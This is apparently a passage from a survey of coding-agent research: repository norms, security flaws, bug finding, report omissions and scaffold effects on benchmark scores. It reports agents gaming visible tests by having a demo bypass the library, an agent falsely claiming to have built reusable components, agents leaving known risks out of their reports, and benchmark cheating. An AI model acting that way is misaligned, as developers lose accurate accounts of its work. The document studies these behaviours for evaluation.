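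In the other condition, the rules were in a local file that the prompt told the agent to read. Agents opened it in 91.6% of runs. The average share of applicable rules they followed rose from 55.7% to 64.4% in mini-SWE-agent and from 58.2% to 67.0% in OpenHands, while the share of issues solved changed by at most two percentage points for any model. The average gain in rule-following across the two scaffolds was 8.75 points. If the file helped only by showing agents rules they would not otherwise have seen, which happened in 79% of runs, the gain in those runs was about 11 points (8.75 / 0.79).

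The gain depended heavily on the type of rule. These are the compliance rates in mini-SWE-agent:

| Type of rule | Location given | Rules in a local file |
|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions | 59.9% | 87.0% |
| Pull request and release information | 36.4% | 51.6% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 15.3% | 26.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| Documentation | 62.7% | 61.1% |

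Agents seem to have broken commit conventions mainly because they didn't know them. Django's convention is to write the first line of a commit message in the past tense and end it with a period, which an agent is unlikely to guess. Models already followed most style rules by default, so the file added little for those.

The rules on AI-assisted contributions, which often require disclosure, were still the least followed. Yang and colleagues got much better results from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by quoting a single disclosure rule. The two studies used different models, but they also differed in the amount of text, since Truong and colleagues' file could contain up to 167 rules. An agent may read a long list and still fail to apply one of its rules when it later writes the pull request.

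Some of the apparent violations are measurement errors, because the programs that check for them are imperfect. Human reviewers rejected about 13% of a sample of 150 of these programs, and 64% of all the programs only approximate the rule they test.

### Collecting a project's norms in advance

An agent that opens a contribution guide still has to work out which sentences apply to its change. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that does this work before any task begins. It records each norm as a required behaviour, the files it covers, when it applies, and any exceptions.

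RepoNorm finds explicit norms by scanning documentation, configuration files and automated workflows. A language model proposes rules, and the system checks each against the quoted source so that, for example, "For new tests, use pytest" does not become a rule that all existing tests must use pytest.

Implicit norms exist only as patterns in the code. A language model proposes a rule based on recurring behaviour, and RepoNorm then lists the functions the rule would cover and looks for counterexamples. He et al. illustrate this with Jinja, a library for text templates. Its `first` and `random` filters both return a special undefined value for an empty list, which suggests that every filter that reduces a list to one value does the same. But `sum` returns its starting value and `join` returns an empty string, so RepoNorm narrows the rule to filters that select an element from the list and checks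 again.

A final check compares both kinds of candidate norms with the current code and, where necessary, the project's history. The accepted norms become pages, sorted by the files they govern, that an agent can open while it works.

To test the system, He and colleagues created RepoNormBench, which has 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects and covers 160 norms. In one Jinja task, Qwen 3.5 Flash passed all 171 functional checks, wrote new tests and updated the function's documentation, but left out the changelog entry that the contribution guide requires. In a task from Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens, DeepSeek V4 Flash added a new way to process text and passed all 18 checks, but its code doesn't recover from a certain kind of malformed text as the existing code does. No document states that norm, so the agent would have had to infer it from the existing code.

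If P_i is the number of norms that a patch for task i obeys and F_i the number it breaks, the compliance rate over T tasks is

Compliance = (1/T) × Σ P_i / (P_i + F_i).

Each model attempted each task once with no extra material, once with general documentation generated by CodeWiki, and once with RepoNorm's pages. He et al. highlight relative gains of 7.42–10.77% for all norms and 11.34–17.69% for norms that the task description omits. The table shows the absolute rates in percent.

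| Measure | Model | No extra material | CodeWiki | RepoNorm | Gain from RepoNorm, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All norms | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.6 | 65.7 | 72.6 | 7.1 |
| | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 63.9 | 62.2 | 68.7 | 4.7 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 5.8 |
| Norms the task omits | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.1 | 52.4 | 61.3 | 9.2 |
| | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 50.1 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 5.7 |
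| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4 | 42.8 | 49.7 | 6.3 |
| Functional tests passed | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.5 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 9.1 |
| | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 44.6 | 44.6 | 52.1 | 7.4 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.6 | 37.2 | 36.4 | 5.8 |

The compliance gains are statistically significant for every model. The functional gains are about as large but not significant, with p-values of 0.052, 0.136 and 0.248 before correction for multiple comparisons, because a single run that either passes or fails is a much noisier measure.

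Most of the improvement was in following norms about tests, documentation, changelogs and style. DeepSeek's compliance with these rose from 33.8% to 49.2%, while its compliance with norms about the program's behaviour was already 96% and hardly changed. Even with RepoNorm, few patches passed the functional tests and obeyed every applicable norm. DeepSeek produced ten such patches in 121 tasks, up from four.

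CodeWiki's documentation didn't consistently raise compliance, so the benefit of RepoNorm's pages can't come just from having more to read. But an agent given a folder of norms learns both what the rules are and that somebody cares about them, and the experiment can't separate these two effects. The pages fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms the checks measured and partly covered another 28, so the remaining failures are weak evidence that these models, all small and inexpensive, couldn't have complied.

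### When agents can run the tests

In all these experiments, the agent could not see the functional tests used for scoring. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) gave agents access to its scoring tests. The Microsoft researchers used GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. They asked it to rebuild an interactive data table, written for the web framework React, as a reusable library for another framework, Angular.

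The test oracle, used to judge whether the result was correct, was a set of 222 tests that compare the new table's behaviour with the original's. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests run on a demo application that is supposed to use it. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them, but its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it could also run them, but the instructions left out this warning and some of the working advice. Agents with access saw the tests' names and results but not their code. The task file was identical in all 18 runs and required reusable building blocks rather than a single large demo.

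Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library or its own version for each of four features: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation.

| Test access | Model | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs where the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Yes, with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 3 |
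| Yes, with warning | GPT-5.5 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Yes, without warning | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

The score of 161 comes from a run in which the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. Like the agents without access, it built a working library.

To confirm the findings, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demo had its own copy of the feature. The same change to a library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Another GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet the agent reported in its final message that it had built reusable table components.

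Here the agents had been told what to build and were able to build it. Both models wrote real libraries when they had no tests to run, and Claude Opus 4.7 combined a perfect score with a working library in four of its six runs with access to the tests. Access also affected things the tests didn't measure. Each of the three libraries Claude built without access had a package manifest, which others need to install the library, and 10 or 11 files of Claude's own tests. None of its six runs with access produced a manifest or tests of its own.

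Part of the difference, however, may come from having to build a demo rather than from seeing the test results. None of the agents without access built a demo, so the researchers wrote one for each library to score it. An agent without a demo can put features only in the library. A condition in which agents had to build a demo but couldn't run the tests would help separate the two effects. The study also covers only one task.

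### Is it fair to score an unstated rule?

An agent can't be expected to satisfy a preference that nobody has expressed, but benchmark tests sometimes require it to. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests from a pull request can be too strict as a general standard because developers wrote them to check one specific change. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that, in an audit of problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

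Human reviewers can be just as particular. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. Projects' rules also contradict each other. Truong and colleagues found that Django requires an issue number in commit messages and Flask forbids one, so an agent can't follow the same convention in both.

The objection is much weaker when the rule is written in the repository. Maintainers expect a new human contributor to read the contribution guide, and the agent can open the same file. The objection is also weak in the Tiktoken case, where no document states the norm but breaking it makes the program fail on text it used to handle. It is strongest for matters of taste, such as whether a reviewer finds a function too long.

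Whether it is fair to score agents on rules the task does not state also depends on what the score is for. If it measures the work left for maintainers, the cause of a failure doesn't matter, because adding a missing changelog entry takes the same time whether the agent couldn't write it or didn't know the rule. If the score is meant to show what a model can do, the prompt should at least mention that project rules count, and the researchers should check that the rules reached the context window. Truong and colleagues did both, and their agents still broke about a third of the applicable rules.

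## Do agents notice security flaws and other bugs when nobody asks?

Security is a fairer test of unstated requirements than most project conventions, because few developers would object if an agent avoided a security hole that the task didn't mention. Researchers can also run controlled comparisons between prompts that leave security out, mention it in general terms, or name the exact flaw.

Most of these experiments measure whether agents write insecure code. But in the invoice repository, the function that logs card numbers already exists, and the agent has no reason to change it. Researchers who test whether agents find existing flaws have mostly asked the agents to look for them.

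### Reminders about security

*BaxBench* (2025) compares prompts that have no security reminder, a general one, or one that names the likely flaws. Its 392 tasks combine 28 small server applications with 14 web frameworks, and the model writes each application from scratch. The researchers test whether the application works and then attack it. One task is an online calculator, which should compute 3 + 4 − 2 but shouldn't execute code that a visitor types in.

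The table shows how often two flaws occurred. Log injection lets a visitor forge log entries, and cross-site scripting lets an attacker run code in other visitors' browsers.

| Flaw | No reminder | General reminder | Likely flaws named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log injection in a logging application | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Cross-site scripting in o1's applications | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.05 |

Without a reminder, OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, nearly always left its code open to cross-site scripting. The flaw almost disappeared when the prompt named it, so o1 was evidently able to prevent it. A general reminder about security helped less and hardly affected log injection, so telling a model that security matters doesn't ensure that it guards against a particular flaw.

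The last column shows only whether models can avoid a flaw they know about. These are also two examples, not averages. A flaw rate can fall just because an application does less, so security results are more informative alongside a measure of whether the code still works.

### Security in repository tasks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from 100 Python repositories. To build each task, they took a commit that fixed a real vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix, and deleted the vulnerable feature. The agent has to write the feature again from a request that doesn't mention security. Tests then check whether the feature works and whether the vulnerability has returned. The benchmark covers 79 types of flaw, including the one in the invoice repository, where sensitive data ends up in a log.

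With Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, 57.0% of solutions worked, but only 11.8% were both working and secure. In one Django task, the agent had to write a function that checks a password against its stored hash. Its code worked, but it returned immediately if the account had no usable password. An attacker can use that difference in response time to find out which usernames exist, so the secure version performs a fake check in that case.

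Zhao and colleagues warn that users who accept code once it passes functional tests will get a vulnerability around 80% of the time. But in every task they tested, a human programmer had originally written the feature insecurely, so the rate in everyday work is probably much lower.

SusVibes also never tested agents without mentioning security, because even its standard prompt included a light reminder to consider it. It compared this prompt with two more specific ones. One had the agent first pick the likely flaws from a list of all the types in the benchmark, and the other named the actual type of flaw.

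| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent picks likely flaws first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Actual flaw type named | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The more specific prompts produced five and six additional secure solutions out of 186, few enough that chance could explain them. Working code fell by 7 points with the prompt that had the agent pick the flaws and by 1.6 points with the prompt that named the flaw. The paper's introduction reports the 7-point drop as if it applied to all the strategies.

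When the agent picked the likely flaws itself, it chose about seven types per task but still often missed the right one. It identified 67% of the actual flaw types in tasks where its solution was secure and 56% in tasks where its solution worked but was insecure. From these rates, we estimate that the agent had listed the right flaw for about 55 of its 93 working solutions, but that roughly two thirds of those 55 were still insecure.

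Naming the flaw helped much less here than in the two BaxBench examples. One possible reason is that the repositories average 236,000 lines, and a flaw type such as "information leak through timing" doesn't tell the agent where the leak would be. Overly strict tests could be another. Endor Labs, a security company that runs SusVibes on new models, found tests that require details an agent could hardly guess, such as a complex error message copied from the original fix. For the 2026 version of the benchmark, Zhao and colleagues checked all the security tests by hand and revised those that depended on a particular implementation.

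### Newer models and ordinary flaws

Newer models do better on SusVibes. In a September 2026 run by Endor Labs, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code produced working code in 87.2% of tasks and working, secure code in 37.4%. About 43% of its working solutions were secure, roughly twice the share for Claude 4 Sonnet. The two results aren't strictly comparable because Endor Labs excludes tasks with unreasonable tests. It also has to detect models that reproduce a fix they memorised in training.

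Better coding performance doesn't necessarily make an agent's code more secure. Endor Labs found that GPT-5.5 produced working code in 87.2% of tasks in the Cursor scaffold and 61.5% in Codex, but produced code that was both working and secure in only 23.5% and 20.1%. Endor Labs later re-evaluated its scores after discovering scoring errors and more cheating, and still reports that security lags far behind functionality.

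Even without a reminder, agents seem to handle more familiar risks better. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 build a web app with logins, file uploads and admin controls. The prompts described the features but left the security choices to the agents. Amplifying, which published the study, reports that Claude Code met 84.7% of the main security requirements and Codex 83.3%. The tests included well-known attacks, such as entering database commands into a form.

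The choice of web framework affected scores more than the choice of agent. Apps built with FastAPI scored 92–96%, while those built with Next.js scored 73–75%. A framework with safe defaults can make an app secure without the agent considering security, so a high score in an unprompted test doesn't prove that the agent noticed the risk. The study covered only 12 sessions.

### When finding flaws is the task

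Agents that often miss flaws when asked to look for them probably won't notice the same flaws unprompted. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested security review on 265 historical changes that had introduced a vulnerability into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The agent received each change, its commit message and the repository, but no description of the flaw. It got credit only if it explained the cause correctly.

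The share of vulnerabilities found (recall) ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 also found about three quarters, and the top four did not differ significantly. The ranking partly reflects the prompts, because the five models in Claude Code were told to report every plausible failure and keep looking after each finding, while the three GPT models in Codex CLI were told to limit findings to the changed files.

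Recall was 69.6% when the cause was in one file and 38.5% when it spanned five or more. Changes that touch more files are harder to review anyway, but the gap was still about 20 points among changes that touched six or more. This is probably because a reviewer often has to connect the changed lines with code elsewhere. For example, a change to Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, made a function expect a different kind of table number, but an unchanged caller still supplied the old kind.

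In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program would later release. All eight agents commented on the file, but four thought the program was failing to release memory, and the three GPT models described a logic error. An agent can therefore find the right lines, and even recognise that something nearby is wrong, without noticing the flaw.

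Ordinary bugs spread over a whole repository are much harder to find. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025, with 2,457 bugs that their maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents asked to audit a whole repository reported only a handful of problems and found less than 1% of these bugs.

The researchers then built a scaffold that divides each repository into small groups of files and starts a separate session for each group. Each session's prompt contains the full text of those files, a description of the project and excerpts of related code. Recall rose roughly tenfold, reaching at most 20.8%, with GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from how the original scaffold organised the search. But even with the relevant files in its prompt, the best agent still missed almost four fifths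 of the bugs.

In every configuration, at most 8.1% of the agents' findings matched a bug that maintainers fixed. Most of the other findings were probably real bugs too. A panel of language models tried to reproduce a sample of findings and confirmed about 85% of them. Where the panel reached a clear verdict and a human grader could also judge the finding, the grader agreed 93% of the time. The agents mostly found different bugs from the ones maintainers fixed. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing case for a format the program is supposed to support, made up 8% of findings and 18% of fixes.

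Paina and colleagues suggest that people tend to fix bugs that cause visible failures or contradict the documentation, while agents find subtle errors in logic. This difference partly explains the agents' low recall in PROBE. It can't fully explain it, because the agents were asked for all the bugs they could find, and the ones they missed were also real.

### Why these rates are only a bound

An agent that is busy with the date parser will probably notice fewer flaws than the same agent asked to search the same code for flaws. Its success rate when searching is then an upper bound on how often it notices them unprompted. Adding a step for noticing to the earlier formula gives the probability of a warning about the card numbers:

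P(reported) = P(surfaced) × P(noticed | surfaced) × P(reported | noticed and surfaced)

Suppose the logging function appears in the agent's context in 90 of 100 runs, and the agent notices the problem in 45 of those and mentions it in 9. The rate of unprompted warnings is then 9% (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09). Asking for a security review could raise all three rates, so an agent with high recall in a review could have almost any lower rate of unprompted warnings.

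The bound holds only for the same model, flaw and code. The 78.1% in the review study comes from changes that all contained a vulnerability, and the agent was shown each change. An agent fixing an unrelated bug isn't directed to the vulnerable code. The whole-repository audits in PROBE don't put a 1% ceiling on what an agent might notice while fixing a bug, because an agent that spends an hour in one file, runs the code and watches it fail could easily notice more there than an auditing agent that barely looked at it. The file-by-file sessions are a better guide, though those agents also read the code without a bug to fix.

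None of these experiments tests whether an agent mentions a flaw unrelated to its task. A direct comparison would use the same repository and flaw and change only the request. Some agents would get only the narrow task, some would also be invited to mention other problems, and some would be asked to review the file. If the invitation alone led to many more warnings, the agents probably could notice the flaw but tended not to look for it or report it unless asked. Repeating the test on copies of the repository without the flaw would show how often agents raise false alarms.

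### Noticing a problem and telling the developer

An agent can notice a problem and leave it out of its report. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django task in which the agent worked out that, with certain custom user accounts, changing a password could later cause a server error on the user's other devices. This risk appeared in the record of the run, but the agent's reports to the user didn't convey it.

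To measure how much information reports leave out, the researchers recorded 37 coding sessions on issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each session had separate steps for investigating, fixing, testing and assessing risk. A language model turned facts from the record, such as failed attempts, decisions and remaining risks, into questions. Another model answered them using different parts of the record, and a judge graded the answers.

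| What the answering model could read | All 37 tasks, all steps | 30 verified fixes, final step |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 0.520 | 0.571 |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 0.736 | — |
| The full context, including reasoning | 0.927 | 0.919 |

The last column covers fixes that passed hidden tests, so failed work alone doesn't explain the gap of about 35 points. The gap also persists on 125 questions that two models independently judged relevant to supervision, with scores of 0.553 from the reports and 0.914 from the full context.

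Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the gap to things the reports mentioned in too little detail, such as a test the agent said it had run without explaining what the test covered. They attributed 42% and 34% to things the reports never mentioned. Some omission is reasonable, since a report that answered every question would be nearly as long as the record.

The gap shows that a developer who reads only the reports would miss much of what happened. It doesn't show that the agent was aware of everything it left out. If the logging function is in the agent's context, a model asked whether the function records card numbers can read the code and answer correctly, even if the agent never considered the function, because the question directs attention to the problem.

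The same objection applies when the agent itself answers the questions. Xu and colleagues questioned separate copies of the agent at each step, and the copies answered 93.6% of the questions correctly. The agent could therefore give the information when asked, but it may have recognised its importance only then. Evidence that the agent was aware of it earlier has to come from the trajectory before the question, as in the Django case.

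The study also can't measure how readily agents report problems outside the task without being asked. The questions were mostly about the agent's own work rather than flaws in neighbouring code, and the last step of each session asked for a risk assessment.

### The cost of more reports

Prompts that encourage agents to report more would also give people more to read. In PROBE, GPT-5.6 Sol reported 8,285 findings at high effort, an average of 414 per repository. The panel confirmed as valid only 64–73% of the findings from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3, compared with 89–95% for the other models it checked.

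A correct bug report can still waste a developer's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would stay unfixed for at least a decade. Some of those bugs may deserve more attention than they get, but if an agent lists them all, the developer could easily miss the warning about card numbers.

In the review study, Yang and colleagues also had agents review versions of the changes with the vulnerability repaired. Seven of the eight models reported fewer problems in these versions, but only 4% to 31% fewer. The remaining reports aren't necessarily false alarms, because the code may contain other flaws. Still, a developer couldn't tell from the number of findings whether the vulnerability was present.

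More attention to security can also harm the main task. The SusVibes agent produced less working code after picking likely flaws, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this was because it focused on security and neglected other requirements. It is less clear whether such prompts also lead agents to edit unrelated code, since the agents in the review study and PROBE only wrote reports.

Longer searches also cost more. In PROBE, raising GPT-5.6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting increased recall from 5.3% to 17.3% and the cost of auditing all 20 repositories from $8 to $131. Specialised security scaffolds had mixed results in the review study. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the median cost. OpenAI's Codex Security cost about five times as much as an ordinary Codex review with GPT-5.6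 sol and lowered recall by 8.3 points, mostly because it more often reported nothing.

An ordinary review by Claude Opus 5.5 took 1.4 minutes and cost an estimated $0.44 per change. At that price, a developer could run a separate security review after every fix without distracting the agent that writes the code. But a review limited to the change would check the new date parsing and could still miss that the function next to it was already logging card numbers.

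## How much does the scaffold or the prompt move a measured score?

The experiments so far mostly measured particular behaviours, such as whether an agent opened a file or obeyed a rule. A benchmark score combines everything an agent does into one number, so it can change with the scaffold even when nobody knows which behaviour changed. Changing the scaffold but not the model has moved scores by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 40 points. Rewording the task has usually moved them much less, unless the new wording also changed the information the agent had.

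### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. It isn't a coding benchmark, so its results can only suggest what might happen in a repository. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on it in three scaffolds, after registering the hypotheses in advance:

- ReAct is a single loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again.
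- Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work into three roles. One plans, one uses the tools, and one checks the answer and can ask for more work.
- Planner-then-executor has the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

Each combination got three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2). The table shows the percentage of Level 2 attempts that succeeded, calculated from Starace's counts. It leaves out runs that hit a technical fault, except in the last column, which counts them as failures.

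| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap with faulty runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

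Starace's headline figure is the 28-point gap for Opus. The fault, an error code from Anthropic's servers that the software couldn't handle, affected only Claude models and only the two planning scaffolds. It occurred where the scaffold had dropped earlier web addresses from the context, so it probably ended mostly long runs on hard questions. Leaving those runs out overstates the planning scaffolds' performance and counting them all as failures understates it, so the real gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and every incomplete combination involved a Claude model.

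An unplanned difference in tools is a bigger problem. In ReAct, the agents had a web browser, while in the two planning scaffolds they had a search tool and a text editor instead. Opus's scores in the two planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, were within 1.3 points of each other. Almost all of the 28-point gap could therefore come from the tools rather than from how the scaffold organised the work.

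Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. They don't at Level 2, and Starace concludes that the prediction failed. But this conclusion depends heavily on ReAct, which has different tools. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, the Level 2 difference is 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus, as predicted. Gemini fits the prediction less well, because it is a strong model and still differs by 11 points. Planning everything in advance also helped Gemini, whereas it hurt Haiku. The experiment gives stronger evidence that scaffolds suit some models more than others, and weaker evidence about the effect of model strength.

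Starace also turned reasoning off for all models to control costs, although the registered plan was to leave it on. A scaffold that makes the model write out a plan may help most when the model can't reason before acting, so the gaps could be smaller in normal use, with reasoning on.

### Claude Code and Codex against simpler scaffolds

In February 2026, METR compared two commercial coding scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, with its own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Many people expect Claude Code and Codex to produce much longer time horizons, since Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised them for their own models.

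METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. In Triframe, copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

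The products may add so little partly because their developers designed them for a person who checks in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck too closely to its to-do list. In one run, it noticed at the last of four steps that its solution was poor but submitted it anyway. METR's tasks also probably differ from the everyday work the products are meant for.

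METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to check whether it had run out of tokens, but the result barely changed. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a model made for Codex, and says only that it doubts using that model would more than double the time horizon. The comparison is therefore evidence against a huge advantage for specialised products, but it does not rule out a moderate one.

### Scores and costs on coding benchmarks

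Score gaps are much larger when one of the scaffolds being compared suits the task badly. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs the same models in several scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) does the same for public submissions to Terminal-Bench 2.0, and *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compares two scaffolds on 7,102 repository tasks.

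| Benchmark | Model | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5, medium effort | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex CLI) |
| 7,102 repository tasks | Qwen3.5 | 33.2% (OpenHands) | 47.3% (SWE-agent) |

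HAL's generalist scaffold requires the model to write Python code for every action, even searching the internet, while SWE-agent is designed for work in repositories. A 34-point gap between them is better evidence of a poor fit than of how much a developer could gain by replacing an ordinary coding scaffold. The public data also can't show which component caused the gap, because different teams built these scaffolds and they differ in many ways.

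Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models to study cost as well as accuracy. In the most extreme cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold per year, so such a switch would cut the price by roughly as much as two years of that progress.

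A scaffold for debugging scientific code made models cheaper to run and more accurate on ScienceAgentBench, but one designed for online research helped some models on GAIA and harmed others. Some specialised scaffolds may also suit their benchmark so closely that they would do worse on other tasks.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that, when they held the benchmark and price constant, scaffolds explained more of the remaining variation in performance than models did. They measured performance as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of tasks solved, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Better models often cost more, so holding price constant removes part of what a better model contributes. The result is therefore about performance at a given price, and it doesn't mean that the choice of scaffold generally matters more for the score than the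 choice of model.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found nearly the opposite with three scaffolds that all suit coding. It ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Even a 0.3% share can mean a noticeable difference in scores. The variance of a pass/fail result is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation between scaffolds could be up to √(0.003 × 0.25), or 2.7 percentage points. By the same calculation, the standard deviation between models could be up to 8.2 points. Inkling's success rate was 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

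Kimi K3's token use varied more across scaffolds than its score did. It used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold. For a developer choosing among several reasonable coding scaffolds, the choice may affect the bill more than the number of bugs fixed.

Small differences in score need particular caution. According to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues found that ten reruns of the same model in the same scaffold differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points on SWE-bench Verified.

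### Thirty-five versions of one scaffold

Developers update scaffolds frequently, often without any action from the user, so the same model can behave differently from week to week. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with one fixed model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct. Each release got two attempts at 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

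The solve rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend over time, and one of the earliest releases had the best score. But token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The initial prompt had become 8% longer, and the agent took 18% more turns. Because the scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, both increases add up over a run.

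One scaffold update rewrote the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool outputs to the model. Token use rose by 52%, and the solve rate stayed at 26%. The update passed all of the project's automated checks, which test whether the software works, not how well an agent performs with it.

Chance seems to explain a good part of the differences that Ben Sghaier and colleagues found between releases, although they rule it out because the two runs of each release gave similar results. If a task has success probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). In their data, the runs disagreed 12.3% of the time, so p(1 − p) averages 0.0615, and a release's score over 100 runs has a standard error of √(0.0615 / 100), or about 2.5 points. With that much noise, the best and worst of 35 equally good releases would typically be about ten points apart. The observed range was 16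 points, so some releases probably were better than others, but picking the best one from this experiment would be risky.

The flat trend may also depend on the ten-minute limit per task. Later releases took more turns, and some of their runs might have succeeded with more time.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day. This benchmark, which doesn't test coding either, puts an agent into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules by playing.

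ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
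|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. The higher-scoring runs also cost less at every setting. At maximum effort, they cost $17,332 instead of $26,098.

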